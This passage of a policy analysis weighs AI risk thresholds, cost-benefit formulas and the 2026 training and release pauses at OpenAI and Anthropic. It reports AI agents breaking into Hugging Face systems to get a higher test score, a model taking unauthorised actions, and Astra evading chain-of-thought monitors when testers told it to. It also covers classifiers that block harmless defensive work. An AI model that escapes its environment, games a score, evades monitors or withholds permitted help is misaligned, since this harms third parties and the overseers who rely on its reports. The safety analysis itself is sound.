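The gross disproportion test has critics in Britain, and the government plans to define it in law for the nuclear industry. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a Supreme Court judgment in Quantum v Baker called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing it with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. In its reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government says excessive caution has led to safety upgrades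 that bring no health benefit. It cites a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

The government planned to finish the change before the end of 2026. But Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had seen significant progress by late September, and that promised clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. If nobody defines the disproportion factor, it can evidently grow until it justifies safeguards that protect hardly anyone.

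### Putting a price on harm avoided

The formula requires a dollar figure for the harm, even if the harm is illness or death. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants, has published a dollar value for avoiding radiation exposure since the 1970s. NRC (2022) sets it at $5,200, in 2014 dollars, per *person-rem* that a safety measure prevents. A person-rem is one rem (a unit of radiation dose) received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people.

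The NRC gets the figure by multiplying the chance of a fatal cancer per person-rem, 0.00058, by the *value of a statistical life*, $9 million. The product is $5,220, which the NRC rounds to $5,200. The value of a statistical life measures how much society would pay to reduce a risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $9 million to prevent one death on average.

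When the NRC first debated the price, published studies gave values from $10 to $980. In 1975 it concluded that there was no consensus and adopted $1,000 as an interim value, then doubled it to $2,000 in 1995. A filter that costs $3,000 for each person-rem it prevents fails the test at $2,000 and passes at $5,200, although the radiation is equally harmful in both cases.

At $9 million per death, the break-even loss of $111 million equals about 12 deaths. The company in the example should therefore install the safeguard wherever a failure would kill 13 people or more, even if it caused no other damage.

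Future harm also needs to be discounted. British analysts reduce future costs by 3.5 percent for each year of delay, because people prefer to pay later. For health and safety benefits, HSE uses an effective rate of 1.5 percent, because people value safety more as their living standards rise. Preventing $1 million of harm ten years from now is worth about $862,000 today at the lower rate and $709,000 at the higher one. The choice of rate matters most for safeguards that a developer pays for now but that prevent harm much later.

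### Who pays for the safeguard and who suffers the harm

The basic rule adds up costs and harms no matter who bears them. In the example, the company and its users pay the $100,000, while most of the $1 billion would fall on people who may never have used the system. If the company expects to pay only 5 percent of the harm, it will value the safeguard at $45,000 a year and leave it out. It has a financial reason to install it only if it expects to pay more than about 11 percent.

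Liability law can raise the share of a harm that the company bears by making it compensate its victims, but it works worst for the largest harms. A company with $50 million in assets can pay for no more than 5 percent of a $1 billion harm, whatever a court orders. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged less for deployments with the safeguard.

Victims would also have to show that the company was responsible. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) acknowledge that people can use a general-purpose model in countless ways, and that its developer cannot foresee or answer for all of them. They note that courts already face this problem, since contributing to a harm isn't enough to make someone liable for it. They want regulators to specify which effects a developer must count. They think limits on developers are especially warranted where a single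 event could cause large-scale harm and no company further down the supply chain could answer for it.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Before the company installs the safeguard, its ten high-stakes deployments cause an average of $10 million of harm a year. In most years they will cause no harm, but the chance of at least one billion-dollar failure over ten years is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5 percent. An average is a good guide to losses that happen often and can be repaired or compensated, but if a failure kills hundreds of people, later years without accidents don't make up for it.

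By this arithmetic, almost any danger would also be acceptable if the system earned enough. Many industries rule this out with a fixed limit. They treat risk above one level as unacceptable whatever the benefit, and risk below a second, lower level as acceptable without further measures. Between the two, risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, the risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission draws a similar line in the United States. It can order whatever it considers necessary for adequate protection of the public, and it uses cost-benefit analysis to help decide on improvements beyond that.

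A safeguard can be worth its cost and still leave more risk than a fixed limit allows. Suppose a regulator allows a billion-dollar failure no more than once in a million years per deployment. The safeguard in the example costs a ninth of the harm it prevents, but it leaves a yearly failure probability of 0.0001, which is 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, it would have to remove 99.9 percent of the risk instead of 90 percent. The company would have to find a stronger safeguard, change the design, or give up the deployment.

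Whoever sets the limit must also decide what it covers. If it applies to each deployment separately, a company can add as many deployments as it likes, and the total risk grows with each one. The US space industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same.

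Somebody still has to weigh lives against benefits when choosing a fixed limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the frequency that regulators accepted for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries instead of working them out.

### Probabilities that are mostly guesses

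Serious harm from AI is hard to predict. Koessler and colleagues point out that there have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest on models and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare events and useless for dangers nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also divided between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them.

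Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, go further and call cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under such high uncertainty. They add that it works poorly for harms that can't be quantified, such as damage to people's rights. This is a strong objection to using the formula for a precise answer, but a weaker one to using it to separate deployments whose stakes differ a thousandfold, as in the example. The routine deployments there would still be far below break-even if the estimate were ten times too low.

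A *safety margin* allows for the uncertainty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to build one into their limits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it should cover improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment, abilities that the tests missed, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. If the company in the example allows for a probability ten times its estimate and a safeguard that removes only half the risk, the break-even loss becomes 100,000 / (0.01 × 0.5), or $20 million. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit such margins.

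Guesswork also makes it easier for companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much the model helps with the idea, another with acquiring the material, and others with the later steps, up to release. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to steer the result. But if all the assessors err in the same direction, their errors multiply. If five steps each have a true probability of one in two and every assessor says one in four, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true probability.

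Climate and disaster planners use another approach, called robust decision making. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. The table of three probabilities is a very small version of this. Protecting the ten high-stakes deployments does well in two rows and loses only $100,000 in the third. That is a better reason to choose it than the $8 million in the middle row.

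### Limiting risk or limiting capability

If developers can't measure a probability well, they can base the decision on something they can measure, such as what the model is able to do. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a model needs stricter safeguards. For example, a developer could require them once a model can guide a beginner through an attack on a water company. A *risk threshold* directly limits the probability and severity of harm. With this kind of threshold, a developer could rule out any release that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one in 10,000.

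In 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed using limits on risk to set limits on capability. A company would decide how much risk to accept, model how a capability could lead to harm, and work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. It would then rely mainly on that level when deciding whether to release a model.

Suppose ten groups a year attempt a particular attack, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The company has decided that its model may add no more than one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a successful attack. The model reaches that limit when it raises each group's chance to two in 100,000, because an extra one in 100,000 for each of ten groups adds up to one in 10,000. The capability threshold is therefore the level of ability that doubles an attacker's chance of success, and the company can look for that level by comparing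 trials with and without the model.

The same example shows how a capability threshold can go out of date. If 50 groups start to attempt the attack, a model that doubles their chances adds five in 10,000, five times the limit, even though it would still get the same result in the trials. A threshold that ignores the likelihood of harm can also be too strict where few attackers exist or defences are good. Koessler and colleagues thought that companies were neglecting this likelihood and asking whether a capability could possibly cause large-scale harm.

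Risk thresholds also use the same units for different dangers, so a company can see whether it spends too much on preventing one and too little on another. If the company sets the limit before it tests a model, it has less room to decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. But two honest teams' risk estimates may differ by a factor of ten or more. Capability tests are more repeatable, although they measure only part of what matters. Koessler and colleagues concluded that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates become more reliable.

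Most proposals since then have tried to improve the estimates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises starting with a few scenarios and wording each limit so precisely that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model exceeds it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a path to harm into measurable steps, assigns a number to each, and applies the method to cyberattacks. Developers or regulators can then compare the result with a risk threshold.

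*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which link the factors behind a risk and update their probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose experts think there is a 10 percent chance that a model gives real help to attackers. The model then fails a safety test that flags 80 percent of models that give such help and 20 percent of those that don't. The probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31 percent. The result still depends on the experts' starting estimate, but anyone who disagrees with that estimate can change it and recalculate.

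Developers need a risk limit to compare the results of these methods with, but they have been slow to state one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because its policy used the term "acceptable" risk without defining how much risk that was. The paper recommends that developers state the most risk they will accept in each field, ideally as a probability and a severity, and keep that figure separate from the test results that trigger safeguards.

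Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that developers still mostly used capability as a stand-in for risk. Many also measured only *marginal risk*, the risk a new model adds over some baseline, and they chose different baselines. If the baseline is always the previous model, the total risk allowed rises with every release. A developer that allows each release to add one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe can add one in 1,000 over ten releases while following its own rule. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of the models existed, avoids this.

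By September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still described a critical need for models that connect capabilities with actual harm. Until developers have better models, they can use the break-even formula in reverse, to find the probability at which a safeguard is worth its cost. For a deployment that could cause $1 billion of harm, the safeguard in the example pays for itself if the yearly probability of that harm exceeds one in 9,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to install it above one in 90,000. Experts who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below such a threshold.

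## The thresholds AI developers use and the delays they have accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind base their strictest safeguards on capability thresholds. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training and withheld functions or whole models from the public, so outsiders can compare what the written rules required with what the companies gave up.

### What triggers stricter safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards. Senior management can approve or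 reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find *zero-day* flaws (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when a person gives it only a general goal.

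OpenAI looks for these abilities with automated tests and expert assessments. The rules date from April 2025 and governed OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026, although the company announced a rewrite that August. Fortune (2025) reported that the rules contain an exception under which OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, so a competitor's decision could loosen OpenAI's safeguards.

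Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. CB-2 covers helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage. Another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, applies if Anthropic observes or expects a large enough acceleration.

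In the third version of its policy, Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment "as needed" if it is ahead of its competitors and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends when Anthropic loses its lead, so if it were two months ahead, it would never have to wait much longer than two months, however dangerous its model was.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. Regular tests should give a warning before a model reaches a level. The developers then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body reviews it before general release. For the most advanced AI-research abilities,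 the review also covers large-scale use within Google.

None of the three companies states in advance how much computation, usefulness or time it will give up. A process engineer who needs SIL 2 can look up the allowed probability of failure and ask suppliers for a price. "Sufficiently minimized" has no such number, so the capability loss depends on how hard the safeguards are to build and when management considers them good enough. Anthropic's rule comes closest to a stated limit because the company's lead caps the delay, but Anthropic has to estimate that lead itself.

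### Three pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's delays in 2026 began with an accident during a cybersecurity test. Its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

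*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. OpenAI had a safeguard that might have caught the breach, but had classified the model as not needing it. Any tiering scheme risks this kind of false negative.

A few weeks later, tests of a different model, Astra, showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It tightened its controls without waiting for proof. This cautious approach fits the earlier calculation, in which a deployment with only an 11 percent chance of being dangerous belonged in the strict tier.

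News reports that summer described an "Astra pause", but OpenAI actually stopped three kinds of work, for different reasons:

- After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, although Astra had played no part in the breach. It used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training.
- It held back larger runs of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for future versions of Astra. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.
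- From 7 August, it stopped any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

Only the third pause followed from the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Teams whose work already met the new controls could continue during the pause.

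The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the breach may delay its work more than the pauses did. Classifiers check the model's activity throughout a training run and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. Constantin puts the extra computation at about 20 percent. With the same number of computers, a 60-day training run would then take 72 days. That delay is nearly as long as the two-week pause, and it would recur on every run of that length. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

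### What the Critical rating required

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI made another test from 20 serious flaws discovered more recently. While working on this test, Astra found two further flaws and used them in an attack. In trials run by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file.

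The rating obliged OpenAI to guard against both misuse and malfunction. It had to stop attackers from using Astra, and it had to detect and contain harmful actions that Astra might take without anyone asking for them. Since Astra could take such actions inside OpenAI too, the safeguards had to apply before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company:

- encrypted the saved copies of the model and restricted access to them;
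- monitored everything the model did with tools, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that it writes out before it acts;
- alerted staff who could stop a task when the monitoring found a problem;
- required the model to pass alignment tests before anyone used it internally, and then limited its use as a programming agent for an initial period.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced that the model might be Critical. Some of that time would have gone into ordinary testing anyway, so the rating probably delayed the release by less than 27 days.

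The safeguards seem to have improved. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra's own training led it to refuse 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI later added to the system card that having no failures in such tests does not prove a model is reliable in other settings.

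The system card also reports that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor did, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI's testers told it to. OpenAI could therefore give up the same 20 percent for monitoring that catches less. In the break-even formula, C would stay the same while r, the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, would fall.

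### What the public did not get

At launch, the public version of Astra could do defensive work such as checking code for security problems, but its safeguards stopped it from creating working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak, its trusted access programme. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) had introduced two levels of access for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and the higher Daybreak Red, which is for more sensitive work.

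In the previous generation of models, such a restriction removed almost all help with advanced security work, both for the public and for approved defenders at the Daybreak Blue level. In testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for defenders, answered 95 percent of requests for this work, including requests to combine several flaws into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent, and the version for Daybreak Blue users answered 2 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

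OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including long-running ones and some with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a company runs through its own software stops. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately intended. It did not say how often they interrupt harmless work, so outsiders cannot compare them with Anthropic's newer classifiers, which refuse 0.05 percent of requests.

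On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra adapted for security work. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers got it at first, because of concern that attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful. Those customers came from the Daybreak Red group, and OpenAI intends to extend access to everyone in the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

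The model is very useful to defenders. It reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and built working attacks on 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity and soon began fixing in new releases. Daybreak Red customers who were not among Astra's first testers had to wait at least nine weeks after its release for this help. During those weeks, anyone with a strong enough model of their own could have found the same flaws.

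Astra already had much of GPT-6 Cyber's ability. On ExploitGym, a harder test of attack-building, Astra scored 42.4 percent and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5 percent. If OpenAI tested both models under similar conditions, the special training added about six points, and the safeguards around Astra are the main difference between what the public and approved defenders can do. OpenAI can apply this restriction quickly and relax it just as quickly for a trusted customer. But an attacker who finds a jailbreak can use the restricted abilities, which would not be possible if the model had been built without them.

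OpenAI delayed another model after Astra, pulling the release of GPT-6.1 in late September amid security worries, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). No incident prompted the delays it announced on 30 November.

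The largest delay is to *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did this mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and security projects. If 100 people do this work for only six weeks, that is about eleven and a half years of labour.

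Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Its existing models remain available, so customers lose only an improvement they were expecting. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the aim is to make sure safety measures keep pace with development. Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one model as well.

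Finally, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company regards this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI. The loss is smaller than two weeks of research because Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made them 20 percent faster, they lose about 2.8 days' worth of work.

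### Why Anthropic chose to wait

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decisions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build it. He thinks stopping development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. But he believes AI is now advancing so fast that companies need to slow down enough to keep it safe.

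He also hopes that rivals will follow. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company that adopts a good practice attracts staff and customers who care about it, and its competitors copy the practice to keep up. A voluntary delay could then do good beyond its effect on one company's models. As evidence, he says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it.

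Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, notes that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

### How much time the delay gains

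A six-week delay at one company probably postpones dangerous AI by less than six weeks, for two reasons. Pretraining is only one part of developing a model, so if Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, it loses less than six weeks of progress. Other companies also keep working. If Anthropic is ten days ahead of its nearest rival and waits 42 days, the rival reaches the dangerous capability first, ten days later than Anthropic would have. The other 32 days put Anthropic behind its rival without postponing the danger further.

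Slowing one company is also a narrower goal than the phrase in Amodei's title can suggest. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level appears in a whole jurisdiction, such as the United States. One company can hardly do that alone unless it has a long lead or its rivals slow down too.

Rivals' progress is a strong argument against treating the delay as a way to gain time for the world, but a weaker one against treating it as a safeguard on Anthropic's own model. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet, and if Anthropic uses the six weeks well, the eventual model will be harder to steal and better aligned. Those benefits could be large even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. To judge them, an outsider would need to know how much the security and alignment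 work achieves, and Anthropic had not finished that work when it announced the delay.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley objected to describing the decisions as just a delay, because Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. The objection is fair, since losing those researchers may slow Anthropic's work on more capable models for longer than the six-week pause does.

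Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more fundamentally that a company has to stay near the front to lead a race to the top, so it also encourages others to build powerful AI faster. He thinks the benefits don't justify this acceleration because he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against the company's interests. Amodei partly agrees about speed, acknowledging that a leading company accelerates the field. They therefore disagree mostly about whether careful engineering can make the risk acceptably small, and a six-week delay provides little evidence about that.

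### Which losses a rule required

| What the company gave up | Did an existing rule require it? | What the company decided for itself |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two weeks of some advanced training | Apparently not; it followed the Hugging Face breach | Which training to stop and for how long |
| OpenAI: internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new controls | Yes, because Astra might be Critical | Which controls were sufficient |
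| OpenAI: about 20 percent extra computation for monitoring | For Astra, a rule required safeguards but did not set this cost | How much to monitor, and on which other models |
| OpenAI: attack-building functions in the public version of Astra | A rule required OpenAI to reduce the risk before release | Which functions to withhold and whom to trust with them |
| Anthropic: several weeks of training in the summer | Apparently not; it followed two incidents | Which training to stop and for how long |
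| Anthropic: at least six weeks before pretraining | No; it had recently raised its own standard | The new standard and the date |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Amodei presents it as voluntary | When the classifiers are good enough |
| Anthropic: 14 days before a new model helps with capabilities research | No; it is an experiment | Which models advance the frontier |

OpenAI's threshold required the company to protect Astra during development, even though waiting until release would have been cheaper. But it did not set the length of the delay or the amount of monitoring, and different managers could have followed the same rule and accepted a much smaller loss.

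The case-by-case decisions addressed dangers that the rules did not cover. A company that acted only when a model crossed a threshold might have kept training after the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI had underestimated the model that caused it. But a company can cancel a voluntary delay as easily as it can announce one. Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November, eleven days before it announced its delays, and its new shareholders may not want further delays.

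Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Such a law would bind competitors too, so a company that waited would lose less of its lead. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a matching improvement.

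Of all these losses, only Anthropic's 14-day wait has a length that the company knows before it trains the model. The wait also doesn't depend on a dangerous-capability test, so Anthropic cannot shorten it by underestimating what a model can do. It could avoid the wait only by deciding that the model doesn't advance the frontier.

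## Restricting some requests and some users instead of the whole model

A delay keeps a new model from everyone, whatever they want it for. Anthropic had tried a narrower restriction in June 2026, when it released the same model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. Over the next five months it tightened and loosened the restrictions on Fable several times.

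### One model in two forms

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched on 9 June, it automatically rerouted certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic included distillation because a rival could use it to copy Fable's abilities into a model without safeguards.

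When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a flagged request from a company using Fable through its own software fails by default, with a stated reason. The company's programmers can choose to send such requests to Opus. The same flag may therefore give a chat user a somewhat worse answer but stop a company's agent in the middle of a task.

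Anthropic lifts the safeguards by subject. Members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software, got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. For biologists, it planned a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. That version would keep the cyber safeguards, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, doesn't need a model that can break into networks.

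Anthropic added these safeguards because of the test results, even though the model had not reached the highest danger levels Anthropic defines. Mythos 5 was in the lower of the two cyberattack tiers in Anthropic's compliance framework, and the higher tier is for models that can run whole operations alone. Anthropic also judged that the model fell short of CB-2, because it could not replace most of the rare experts whom a team needs to develop new biological or chemical weapons. But it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the model could probably speed up the work of well-funded expert teams. A developer that added safeguards only after a model had definitely crossed a threshold would have released the full model to everyone.

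### How much cyber ability the public lost

Anthropic did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The classifiers fired so consistently in its tests that it considers Fable's performance on such tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. The loss is therefore roughly the difference between Mythos 5 without safeguards and Opus 4.8:

| Test | Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a general description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
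| OSS-Fuzz | Find a new flaw that crashes up-to-date software | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Use such a flaw to write to the program's memory, or do worse | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Complete the steps towards taking over a browser's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn a known crash into a full working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% |

For Fable users, the restriction lowered scores by about 6 percentage points on reproducing known flaws and 80 points on building attacks against Firefox's JavaScript engine. It reduced the more dangerous ability far more, as a selective safeguard should. It also affects defenders, who sometimes build a working attack to learn whether a flaw needs urgent repair.

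On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. The runs lasted up to 300 turns, and the classifiers flagged them after an average of 27. Nobody in these runs was trying to evade the classifiers.

The size of the loss also depends on the fallback model. By September Anthropic had a stronger model, Opus 5, which built working Firefox attacks in 52.4 percent of trials. Fable 5.1, the next version of the public model, still sent flagged cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8 on most interfaces. A stronger fallback would have given honest users better answers, but it would also have restored some of the ability the classifiers were meant to withhold.

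### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that it knows are likely harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra blocking a *safety margin*. Anthropic wants to block harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws in a program. The safety margin extends the blocking to some requests that are closer to clearly harmless.

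Because of the margin, a harmful request is still blocked even if it looks somewhat safer than it is. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary may also unlock only requests from the margin, which are unlikely to do damage. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

How readily to block requests depends on how much a wrong block costs the user. Suppose a harmful request that gets through does $1,000 of damage on average, and refusing a harmless one costs the user $5 worth of time. Blocking is then worthwhile if the chance that a request is harmful exceeds about 0.5 percent. If the user instead gets an answer from a slightly weaker model and loses only $1, the threshold drops to about 0.1 percent. It therefore makes sense to redirect more requests to a weaker model than one would refuse, provided that model gives an attacker little help.

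At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. In August it wrote that it had launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked". Both statements can be true if few sessions concern biology. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 sessions do, and 190 of those trigger a fallback, along with 250 sessions on other subjects. Then only 440 sessions, or 4.4 percent, trigger a fallback, but biology users lose access to the model in 95 percent of their sessions.

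The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, points out that the 5 percent includes justified fallbacks. The classifiers must therefore have wrongly disrupted a smaller share of sessions. But people in one profession could still lose more than the average user. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics, according to a report from the magazine CSO that longform.social reposted. His experience doesn't show how often this happened to others, but it does show that the cyber classifiers also caught ordinary defensive work.

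Business customers also lost some privacy, whether or not they ever triggered a classifier. Anthropic required them to let it keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests and for false positives. It promised not to train models on the data. Some companies choose suppliers that store none of their data, and for them this loss could matter more than an occasional weaker answer.

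### A limit that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on helping to build the largest AI models, including work such as designing AI chips and the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable might speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was.

At first, users could not tell when this restriction applied. A commenter in the *System Card* thread on the discussion site Hacker News quoted the original wording, which said the interventions would limit Claude's effectiveness and "will not be visible to the user". On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the design to send flagged requests of this kind to an Opus model, as with the other subjects.

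Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to evade, because attackers who see each block can change the wording and try again. But honest users lose more from a hidden limit than from a fallback that they are told about. An engineer who gets a deliberately poor answer may blame the method, drop a good design and lose a week. With a notice, the engineer could ask another model or complain. Outside researchers who test the model would also get scores that are too low without knowing why.

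This restriction also protects Anthropic's business, since the developers it slows down are potential competitors. If outsiders cannot see when a company applies such a rule, they can hardly judge whether it does so for safety or for profit. A visible fallback at least lets customers count how often the rule is applied to them.

### The export controls of 12 to 30 June

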